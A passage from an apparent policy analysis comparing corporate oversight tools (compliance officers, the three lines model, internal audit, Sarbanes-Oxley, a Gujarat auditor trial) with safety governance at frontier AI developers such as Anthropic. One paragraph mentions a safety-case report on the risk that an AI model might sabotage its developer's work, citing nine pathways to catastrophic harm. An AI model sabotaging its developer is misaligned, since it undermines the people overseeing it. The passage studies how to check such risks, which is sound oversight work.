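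Heineman acknowledged the objection that these two executives depend on the chief executive and may fear losing shares they have not yet earned. He replied that culture matters more than reporting lines, because a good chief executive wants candid advice and an independent officer will achieve nothing under a bad one. But many chief executives fall between these extremes. A reporting line could matter a lot when a generally honest chief executive is impatient about one profitable deal. Heineman's example of success was Siemens, which put compliance under a new general counsel after a bribery scandal. But Siemens had also replaced its chief executive, so any improvement could have come from the new leaders.

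In a 2014 article that Armour and colleagues cite, the law professor Michele DeStefano similarly argued that removing compliance from the general counsel's oversight "may not necessarily be in the public's best interest". Armour and colleagues found no consensus among scholars or companies.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Heineman would let the CCO go to the board at any time, including with a complaint about the general counsel. They still disagree about who should supervise the officer's ordinary work. On that question, Heineman's point about expertise applies with some force to AI, since few people can judge whether a test has drawn out a model's full abilities, and many of them work in the research department. A safety officer kept wholly apart from that department might be independent but badly informed.

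### Evidence on whether compliance programmes work

In a 2018 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 85 percent of the responding companies rated their compliance programmes well above average for their peers, according to Armour and colleagues. Most companies cannot be well above average, so these ratings are weak evidence of the programmes' quality.

Armour and colleagues used public filings and a register of corporate prosecutions to study board compliance committees. They chose these committees because companies must disclose them but rarely publish anything about the rest of their compliance programmes. Even in finance and pharmaceuticals, no more than 30 percent of companies had such a committee. Companies that had set one up at least two years earlier were less likely to face prosecution. Those that had set one up within the past year were more likely to, probably because boards hurry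 to create a committee once they discover misconduct.

The first result is encouraging, but it does not establish that committees prevent crime. Companies that create one before any scandal may simply have more careful managers. Prosecutors are also more lenient with companies that have good programmes, so a committee could reduce prosecutions without reducing misconduct. But a good programme also detects more misconduct, which could hide a real improvement. A board committee also differs from a compliance officer with a protected job, so the study is only indirect evidence about Rule 38a-1.

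The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that many compliance programmes are cosmetic. A court can easily see that a company has a code of conduct, a hotline and a compliance officer, but it has trouble seeing whether employees behave any better. If the law rewards the visible features, it gives companies a reason to buy them and lawyers and consultants a reason to sell them. Misconduct could even rise, because companies would expect smaller penalties.

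In settlements with companies, prosecutors have often asked for a compliance post that reports to the board, which is easy to verify, and less often for evidence that this reporting line changes anything. One study of 254 agreements from 2001 to 2012 found that only 54 required the company to evaluate whether its compliance programme was working. Armour and colleagues were later able to read the terms of 329 settlements and guilty pleas by public companies. Of these, 115 placed some obligation on the board and 96 created a post that reported to it, but only four required a board compliance committee.

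Incentives elsewhere in a company can defeat a compliance programme, as happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank gave branch staff strong financial rewards for selling customers more products, and employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. It paid about $2 billion in fines and dismissed more than 5,000 people. More compliance staff might have caught the fraud sooner, but preventing it would have meant changing the sales targets and accepting somewhat lower profits. A developer that rewards teams for releasing models on schedule would create a similar problem for its safety officer.

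Frontier developers will also find it harder than banks to learn whether their programmes work. A bank can count fraudulent accounts, but AI catastrophes are rare, so a board would learn very little about how good its safety officer is from several years without one.

### When the safety officer is a founder or research head

A developer's board could adopt most of the protections in Rule 38a-1 without a new law, since boards can ordinarily decide how a company appoints, pays and removes its senior officers.

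| Protection for a fund's CCO | How a developer could adopt it | What it would lack without a law |
|---|---|---|
| The board, including most independent directors, approves appointment and pay | Board resolution | Anything to stop a later board from repealing it |
| Only the board can remove the officer | Board resolution, repeated in the officer's contract | The same |
| Yearly written report to the board | Board resolution | A regulator with the right to read it |
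| Private meetings with independent directors | Board resolution | Little, if the meetings are regular |
| Ban on coercing or misleading the officer | Company policy | Penalties that management does not control |
| Policies must be good enough to prevent violations of law | The board can set a goal for its framework | An external standard for judging whether the framework meets it |

These changes would most help a hired officer, such as OpenAI's head of preparedness. Dismissal can cost an employee with unvested shares a great deal of money. Some banks have dismissed or sidelined risk managers who objected to what the business was doing. Objecting to a release would be less risky for the officer if the board alone could remove them or cut their pay.

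These protections would do less to make a founder independent. Jared Kaplan would keep his Anthropic shares if he lost the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and making the post more secure would not remove his financial stake or his role in leading the research. The threat of removal by the board would also be weaker than at a fund, where a chief compliance officer who hides a problem may lose their career. A founder removed as RSO could remain chief science officer and a major shareholder.

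Protection from dismissal would still be useful in a dispute with the chief executive, because the RSO can block a release or an amendment only while in the post. A rule that only the board may remove the RSO, and only with the support of most independent directors, would make this veto much harder to evade. But because the RSO is also an executive, the rule would not give the directors anyone outside management to tell them when the RSO and the chief executive are both wrong.

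The board could divide the job. The founder would keep the power to block a release, and a separate compliance officer, with protections like those of a fund's compliance officer, would interpret the policy, receive complaints and report to the independent directors. This officer would have less standing than a founder but would also need less, because the officer would inform the directors, not overrule the chief executive. To avoid the isolation that worried the SEC, the officer should work inside the company and get test results directly from the staff who produce them.

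A fund's chief compliance officer must report material policy changes. An AI developer's compliance officer could also state in the yearly report whether each amendment loosened a safeguard. Directors who approve amendments, as Anthropic's do, would then have a second opinion from someone who had no part in proposing them.

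## The three lines model: separating risk-taking, challenge and internal audit

The three lines model divides the work of controlling risk across a whole company. The people who run the business manage the risks they create (the first line), specialists support and challenge them (the second line), and internal auditors check the work of both (the third line). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, published the current version, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, in July 2020.

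The three lines are roles, not departments, and operate at the same time. A company may combine first-line and second-line roles, even in one person, but internal audit has to stay separate from management. The IIA considers second-line staff "never fully independent" because their advice and challenge are part of management's decisions. This applies even to a chief compliance officer (CCO) or chief risk officer (CRO) who reports directly to the board.

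Internal auditors do not assess their own work, so if the head of internal audit also runs compliance, the board needs a qualified outsider to audit compliance.

### One finding, from the engineers to the board

Suppose a developer has built a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Its engineers tested the filter thoroughly in English, but the company sells the model worldwide and nobody has tried the filter in other languages.

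The product team owns this risk. Its managers should notice the gap and either test the filter or hold back the release. They remain responsible even if a risk specialist also misses the gap.

The risk team should ask for the results in each language and, on finding that there are none, recommend a delay. The engineers might reply that the filter responds to the meaning of a request, so the language should not matter. The risk team can judge that reply only if it understands how such filters fail. If the two teams cannot agree, the CRO can take the dispute to the chief executive and, if necessary, to the board's risk committee.

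Internal auditors would ask why the company came so close to releasing an untested filter. They might examine ten safeguards and find the same gap in four of them, because the risk team's checklist has no question about languages. They report the flaw in the checklist to management and the board, along with who will correct it and by when. Correcting it will also improve safeguards that the auditors did not examine. The directors can press management if the deadline passes, and the auditors return later to see whether the new checklist works.

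### Origins and adoption

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, called the model's origins opaque. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport or quality control. One of the first explicit references to it was in a 2003 report by Britain's Financial Services Authority. Regulators began recommending the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and the IIA published its own version in 2013. The IIA later dropped "defense" from the name, explaining that risk decisions are also about seizing opportunities (IIA, 2020).

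Schuett cites two surveys on adoption of the three lines model. In 2015, 75 percent of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries reported that their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88 percent of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland reported the same, as did 96 percent of those at financial institutions. Both surveys probably overstate adoption among companies overall, because they missed companies without internal auditors.

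### Who would form each line at an AI developer

Schuett found no public evidence that large technology companies or AI research laboratories had adopted the model, although the technology companies did have internal auditors. The table shows Schuett's proposal for AI developers.

| Line | Who would form it | Main reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads or product managers, under the executive in charge of research or technology | Up through management, which reports to the board |
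| Second | A risk team under a CRO, plus legal and compliance staff | The CRO reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | An internal audit team | The head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee |

Schuett would usually put one executive in charge of the first line, because two can each assume the other is handling a problem. Large technology companies could widen the work of their existing risk and audit teams, which focus mostly on risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits. Research laboratories usually had neither team and would need to create both, though Schuett noted one exception, OpenAI's preparedness team.

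Under this scheme, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would belong at the top of the first line. He also has second-line tasks as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The IIA's model permits one person to do both, but the overlap makes a separate internal audit team more important, because the officer who should challenge the research also helps lead it.

### Where safety researchers belong

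Safety researchers are hard to place in the three lines model because they do several kinds of work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work because it builds a safeguard into the product. Deciding whether that training is good enough, and telling the product team if it is not, is second-line work. Testing for dangerous capabilities could belong to either line, because product managers need the results to manage their own risks and the risk team needs them to challenge those managers.

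Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only advise those who are. By the same test, a safety team that owns a safeguard and can approve it for use would be in the first line, whatever its name. Schuett doubted that companies should give second-line duties to technical safety teams, partly because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

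That advice is hard to follow at a frontier developer, because the people who understand a safeguard best often helped to build it. Anthropic's first report on the risk that its own model might sabotage the company's work is an example. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. A risk department staffed mainly by former bankers would have struggled to write the report. An internal stress-testing team reviewed it, and METR reviewed it from outside.

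A developer could assign these roles safeguard by safeguard. The researcher who built the filter for cyberattacks could assess the one for biological weapons, but not their own. This would make better use of scarce experts than permanently dividing them into builders and assessors. But colleagues who assess each other's work may become lenient, particularly if they share a manager whose bonus depends on the release. Researchers assessing a safeguard should therefore report to the CRO for that task, and no internal auditor should have recently worked on it.

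### Anthropic's board as the third line

In his personal essay *The Checklist* (2024), Samuel Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described the company's board as its third line. He wrote that the board, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and outside partners, gave an independent perspective on important safety decisions and was ultimately responsible for approving the release of new frontier models.

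An online commenter replied that the board was not independent, since it had two executives, an investor and one other person. The chief executive was also clearly involved in the plans the board was supposed to check. Another commenter defended calling the board independent because the LTBT would have the right to choose three of the five directors from that November. But the LTBT had been slow to use its powers. It gained the right to appoint one director in autumn 2023 but did not do so until May 2024, and by September it had not filled a second seat it had controlled since July.

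The objection about the board's membership is weaker now because the LTBT can elect a majority of the seven directors, though Dario Amodei is still a director and his sister chairs the board. The directors also have a smaller role in releases than Bowman described. Under the current policy, management ordinarily makes release decisions and informs the board afterwards.

In the IIA's model, the third line, internal audit, reports to the board, so even a fully independent board would not be a third line itself. The IIA notes that people sometimes call internal audit the board's "eyes and ears". Outside directors work part-time and cannot spend weeks comparing test records or interviewing engineers. Anthropic's roughly yearly outside review does some of this work, but it covers only procedure.

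### How an AI developer could set up internal audit

Gomez and colleagues worked out in some detail what an internal audit team at a frontier developer would do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits by subject:

| Subject | What auditors test | How quickly the results go out of date | Cost | Main blind spot |
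|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether capability tests and safeguards work | Fast, as users find ways around safeguards | High | Theft of the model |
| Systems | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, on what information, and whether they follow the framework | Slowest | Low | Whether technical controls work |

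Governance audits are a natural place to start because they are cheap and require little confidential information, but a company with excellent paperwork can still have poor controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but staff had not fixed known software vulnerabilities, which an audit of the documents alone could have missed.

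**Staff.** A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer must give outsiders broader access to its secrets. The firm may also hesitate to criticise a client that buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

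A company can outsource internal audit at first and bring it in-house later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. A small AI developer could do the same, though it would have to decide early which secrets the outside firm may see.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, roughly three will appear between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance and other slow-changing subjects, more frequent audits for a few high-risk areas, and rapid reviews after surprises such as a safety incident.

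Software can also check some controls continuously, such as whether anyone has opened a model's files without permission. This saves staff from answering the same requests every few months. But someone has to audit the software, and the software cannot judge whether a release was wise.

The audit schedule also needs regular review. Auditors following a plan approved in January may focus on last year's biggest risk while a new model creates another. Revising the plan every quarter takes little of the engineers' time, because the head of audit does most of the work.

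Auditors need different information for different conclusions. Organisation charts and board minutes show who should make a decision, and written procedures describe how. To learn whether people follow those procedures, auditors also need interviews and incident records. Checking the model itself may require test results, system logs or the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour and the most attractive target for theft.

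Auditors normally expect unrestricted access, but at a frontier developer this could create a serious security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access that their task requires, with the most sensitive work done in sealed computer systems from which nobody can export data. Developers can also limit the time and volume of access, as OpenAI did when it let the outside evaluator Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of two models for a set period and at a controlled rate. If a company withholds evidence that the auditors need, the auditors should say so in their report and give only limited assurance.

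### Auditing one release decision

Suppose the internal auditors review a model release from last quarter. They begin with the safety framework, the minutes of the release meeting and the written limits on acceptable risk. These documents should require capability tests on the final model, a written opinion from the risk team and a recorded decision. If the procedure omits one of those steps, it is badly designed, even if people followed it carefully.

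The auditors then find out what people actually did. Several of their checks could come from a list by Gomez and colleagues:

- Compare the digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with that of the model the company released.
- Look for safety concerns that remained unresolved at the time of release.
- Compare the test results with the company's limits.
- Find out whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities.
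- Search earlier decisions for any that the framework stopped or materially changed.

If the framework has never changed a decision, its limits may be too loose to matter. Other possible explanations are that all the models were comfortably safe or that engineers fixed problems before the release meeting. The auditors would need to look at earlier drafts and talk to the engineers before drawing a conclusion.

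In this example, the fingerprints differ because engineers trained the model for another two weeks after the tests. One evaluator had emailed to ask for new tests, but the request is not in the minutes. The framework requires new tests only after a "material" change, and the officer who interprets it considered two weeks of training immaterial.

The auditors can show that the tested and released models differed, that nobody recorded the reason for skipping new tests, and that the minutes omit the evaluator's objection. A breach would be harder to show, because the company decides what "material" means. Their report might rate the problem as serious and recommend testing the released model and defining "material". Management would reply in writing, name an executive to make the changes, and set a deadline.

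Management could follow the second recommendation by defining "material" so narrowly that two weeks of training would never count. An auditor who checked only for compliance would find little to object to. The IIA also asks internal auditors to judge whether risk management is adequate, so they can warn the board that the definition is too narrow. But without an external standard for how much training requires a new test, the directors would have to choose between the auditors' judgement and management's.

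### Criticisms from banking

Banks used the three lines model widely and still had a series of scandals. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of a British inquiry into the industry's conduct, concluded that the model had failed partly because the lines were not clearly separated and staff who brought in revenue had higher status than those who checked them. The commission said governance at large banks gave the appearance of control without the reality, and compared it to a Potemkin village.

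One objection to the model is that it creates false security. A business manager may take less care because a risk team will look at the decision, while the risk team relies on the auditors to catch anything it misses. Davies and Zhivitskaya reported the argument that spreading responsibility in this way makes everyone less accountable. In response, the commission proposed keeping the lines, separating them more clearly and making named senior people answerable for particular risks. It also wanted individual outside directors to be personally responsible for protecting the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. It warned that reorganisation alone was very unlikely to work.

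Second-line staff may also lack the skill or confidence to challenge the business. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) discuss Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The bank's control departments noticed irregularities and asked about them repeatedly, but Kerviel gave false answers and nobody challenged those answers forcefully enough. Arndorfer and Minto point out that banks paid risk-takers considerably more than the people checking them, which made it hard to attract experts to control work.

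AI developers may find this problem harder than banks do. Like banks, they compete for a small number of experts, but the methods their risk teams would use are less settled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Equal pay for researchers who move into the risk team would help with recruitment, but it would not give them an agreed method for judging a safeguard.

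A skilled risk team can still fail if all its information comes from the business it oversees. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis*, conducted 61 interviews and spent 17 weeks inside major financial institutions in London. She found that getting accurate and complete information to the people overseeing risk was a continuous struggle. An AI developer could reduce the problem by giving its risk team the original test results rather than the product team's summary. The product team might still have chosen which tests to run, so the risk team should also be able to order its own tests.

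Internal auditors can find the right problem but report it too late. According to Arndorfer and Minto, auditors at the Swiss bank UBS discovered weaknesses at a desk trading investments based on American mortgages, but took months to finalise their report. A similar delay at a frontier AI developer could last until after the next model's release. Auditors should therefore tell the board about an urgent problem before they finish the full report.

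Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of outside auditors and bank supervisors who would share information with the internal auditors. Davies and Zhivitskaya thought extra lines would make the model too complicated. Management would find it harder to overrule outsiders, but the proposal would work for an AI developer only if there were a supervisor with the knowledge and legal power to do the job.

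Defenders of the model blame its failures on how companies use it. The consultants Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argued in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* that half-hearted adoption produces poor results. *Blurred lines* by Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020) gives this argument some support. They interviewed 19 financial professionals, and many of those in the first line said that the risk practices already existed and only the labels were new. But the model could never be shown to be at fault if its defenders put every failure down to poor adoption.

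### Evidence that it works

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to adopt it, and companies apply it so differently that comparisons are difficult. Its popularity is weak evidence in its favour, because companies may adopt it to satisfy regulators or because others have. The banking scandals are also weak evidence against it, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

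The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. This comparison removes many differences between companies, but the sample was small and managers may perceive less risk without losses falling. Other studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. These findings make it plausible that auditors could find ordinary weaknesses at an AI developer, but they do not show that auditors could prevent a rare catastrophe.

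Firms do not always fix the weaknesses they find. The Chartered IIA's *FCA fines parliamentary briefing*, on penalties imposed by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that many of the fined firms had received internal warnings, sometimes years earlier, and had failed to act. The Chartered IIA represents internal auditors and was lobbying for stronger audit requirements, so it had reason to emphasise cases in which auditors were right. Those cases are also a reason to examine the directors who receive audit reports, as well as the auditors.

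## Sarbanes-Oxley: audit committees, outside auditors and standards set by others

Directors can ignore what auditors tell them, and auditors may hold back if the people they criticise also hire them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses both problems for companies with shares listed in America, but only for their financial reports. Congress passed it in July 2002 after two very large accounting frauds.

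### What Enron and WorldCom exposed

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate companies. The accounting rules of the time allowed this if, among other conditions, outsiders had put in equity worth at least 3 percent of a partnership's assets. One partnership, Chewco, had less outside equity than that. In November 2001 Enron had to add Chewco and other partnerships to its accounts, which erased nearly $600 million of profit reported since 1997. The company filed for bankruptcy the next month.

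Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked at Andersen. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

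Enron's audit committee had excellent credentials. Its chair was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. But *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) found that another member had a $72,000-a-year consulting contract with Enron.

WorldCom, a telephone company with the same auditor, used a simpler method. It recorded billions of dollars in fees it paid other companies to carry its calls as if it had spent the money on equipment. A company deducts a running cost from profit at once but spreads the cost of equipment over years, so a $1 billion bill recorded as equipment that lasts ten years lowers this year's profit by only $100 million. In 2002 WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries. The chief financial officer asked Cooper to postpone the work. She went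 to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within weeks the company disclosed $3.8 billion of false entries.

### The working parts of the Act

Section 301 puts the outside auditor under a committee of independent directors. The SEC implemented it through Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing companies that do not comply. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its fee, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management. Members may not be executives of the company or take consulting or advisory fees from it. The fee rule would have excluded the director with the Enron contract. The committee can hire its own lawyers and experts, and the company must pay what the committee considers appropriate, because directors might otherwise have to ask the chief financial officer to fund an investigation into that officer's own conduct.

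The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, controls or auditing, and employees must be able to use it anonymously. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed more of them than auditors had.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in controls and any fraud involving management. Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20. Executives can still claim ignorance, as Enron's former chief executive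 did before Congress, but they will now have signed a statement about what they checked.

Under section 404, management must also assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion. Both look for material weaknesses, flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts won't be caught in time. If management finds even one, it cannot call its controls effective, even if the accounts are correct. A report on controls can therefore warn investors before anything has gone wrong, which would be valuable in a field where the danger is a rare catastrophe.

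Several sections keep the auditor from becoming too close to the client. Section 201 bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial software, valuing its assets or acting as its internal auditor, among other services. Section 203 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to hand the audit over to colleagues after five years, although the firm itself can stay for decades. Section 206, the cooling-off rule, bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on the company's audit for that firm during the year before the new audit began.

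The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors under the SEC's oversight. Previously, audit firms had reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. In 39 percent of the audits it examined in 2024, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so this figure probably overstates the problem across the profession, and an opinion without enough evidence can still be right.

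The PCAOB is less secure than it may appear. The Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal in 2010, and the SEC dismissed its chair in 2021. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. The SEC then replaced most of the members in early 2026. Abolition would have changed who inspects auditors but not the accounting standards.

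### Standards that the audited company does not write

The Act relies on a separate body to define what makes a set of accounts correct. That body is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation whose standards the SEC recognises. Its members must cut their ties with former employers, and it publishes drafts for comment before it adopts a standard. Section 109 funded it through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so it no longer depended on voluntary contributions from the firms and companies that use its standards.

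Anthropic had to apply an accounting rule that a company preparing to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to choose for itself. Its share-offering document reported a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributed to the rising price of Anthropic's stock. The company had issued notes that holders could convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for the company that owes them. Cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

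Under the SEC's Rule 13a-15(c), management must also judge its controls against an outside standard, a recognised framework from a body that followed due process and distributed the framework widely for public comment. Most American companies use the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations that includes the IIA. The 2013 version has 17 principles, on subjects such as assessing the risk of fraud and correcting weaknesses promptly.

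The company still designs the controls. Suppose one clerk can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve payments to that supplier. The clerk could invent a supplier and pay it. The company might split the two jobs, buy software that stops one person from doing both, or have a manager review every new supplier. COSO does not prescribe which. But if management left the gap open and declared its controls effective because it trusted the clerk, the auditor would ask why.

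The standards also contain vague words. "Material" has no fixed percentage in securities law, just as it had none in the example of the developer that retrained its model for two weeks after testing. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and in 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely only on a rule of thumb that errors below 5 percent do not matter. A company first judges for itself what is material, but its auditor, the SEC and a court can each disagree, and the company cannot change the definition to settle the dispute.

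In terms of the five powers, a listed company applies the accounting rules and is the first to interpret them. It does not write or amend them, and it cannot choose to go unchecked.

Rules set by outsiders are not necessarily neutral or wise. When the FASB proposed in 1993 that companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from profit, technology companies lobbied hard against it, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 to oppose the proposal. The FASB retreated and did not require the deduction until 2004, after Enron's collapse had weakened the opposition. The 3 percent rule for partnerships was also an external standard, and Enron built its structures around it. But the rule set a fixed threshold, so when Chewco missed it, Enron's accounts could be shown to be wrong. Some of the same companies would lobby over external standards for AI, and developers would probably learn to design around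 them too.

### What the Act cost and whether it worked

The SEC expected the section 404 assessment to cost the average company about $91,000 a year. In a survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, larger companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Companies had some reason to stress the cost because they were paying it, but exaggeration does not explain the whole gap. In 2007 regulators let auditors focus on the riskiest controls, and costs fell.

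In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. They found that its direct costs were substantial but fell over time, and were most burdensome for small companies. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, and people who worked with it credited the Act, but the research linking the improvement to the Act was weak. The Act applied to nearly every listed company at about the same time, while exchanges were changing their rules and investors were becoming warier, so there was no good comparison group. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the Act had benefited society overall.

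Exemptions for small companies allow better comparisons. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, since only the larger ones had to comply at first. Compliance nearly doubled audit fees and made reported earnings more conservative, but it lowered the market value of small companies. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines companies that were exempt only from the auditor's opinion on controls. It estimates that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some of them had weak controls that management had failed to report, and they lost about $719 million in earnings as a result.

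The second estimate depends on the researchers' guess about which companies had hidden weaknesses, but it suggests that managers find fewer faults in their own controls when no outsider will check. The cost objection is also much weaker for frontier developers than for the small companies that suffered most. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects about $117 billion from its share sales after fees. Even a safety audit ten times as expensive as the average first-year section 404 assessment would cost less than 0.05% of that.

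### The Gujarat trial: changing who assigns and pays the auditor

Researchers cannot assign accounting laws to companies at random, but economists ran a similar experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

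About half the plants kept the old system. At the others, the researchers made several changes together. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Many auditors had previously charged less than honest measurement cost. Independent engineers also visited a random sample of plants to repeat some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

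The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they were still believable.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules while still distorting their readings at the others. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements, rather than from finding more honest auditors.

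Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of the standard deviation across plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate numbers. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors its policy.

This is much stronger evidence than anything available on audit committees, but it has limits. Because the reforms came as a package, we cannot tell from the trial how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The auditors were small consultancies, and a large accounting firm with a reputation to protect might behave better under the old incentives, although Andersen's reputation did not help. The trial also went further than Sarbanes-Oxley does. An audit committee takes the choice of auditor away from management, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who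 wants to be reappointed still has a reason to please the company.

Governments could apply most of the Gujarat design to AI. A central body could assign outside reviewers to developers' risk reports and pay the reviewers from a levy on developers, much as listed companies fund the FASB. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests for dangerous abilities on the same model, which would expose invented results and probably much carelessness.

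Random assignment would help less with the judgement that follows the test. The engineers in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit that the plant had not set. Two honest teams testing a model could get identical scores and still disagree about whether it would "significantly help" someone build a weapon. If the developer makes the final decision on what that phrase means, random assignment gives the public a more truthful measurement, but the developer still sets the limit.

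### How Anthropic's accounts and risk reports are checked

Anthropic became subject to these rules as a listed company when its shares began trading on November 19. As a "controlled company", it does not need a majority of independent directors on its board, and it may let directors who are not independent set executive pay and choose board candidates. Its audit committee must still have at least three members, all of whom meet the independence test in Rule 10A-3.

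Dario and Daniela Amodei cannot serve on the audit committee because they are executives, which leaves at most five of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoints and removes four directors, so the committee could consist entirely of people whom the founders did not elect. Newly listed companies need only one independent committee member at the start, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

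The section 404 reports will take longer. Under the SEC's long-standing transition rule, a newly public company can leave out management's assessment of controls and the auditor's opinion until its second annual report. For Anthropic, that would be the annual report for 2027, due in early 2028. Anthropic is too large to qualify as an "emerging growth company", a status that can postpone the auditor's opinion for up to five years.

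Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Nasdaq requires every member of an audit committee to be able to read financial statements and at least one to have real financial experience. It has no matching rule requiring anyone on a safety committee to be able to read the results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

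The table compares the checks on the company's annual accounts with those that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets for Risk Reports.

| | Annual accounts | Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The FASB, under the SEC's authority | Anthropic |
| Who answers for the contents | The chief executive and chief financial officer, who certify them under threat of prison | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate |
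| Who chooses the outside checker | The audit committee | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval if the trustees have demanded the review |
| When an outside check is compulsory | Every year, before the company files its annual report | When the trustees demand one; a separate, roughly yearly review covers procedure |
| What the checker can conclude | That the accounts do or do not comply with the standard | That the analysis is or is not convincing |
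| Who inspects the checker | The PCAOB | No one under the RSP |

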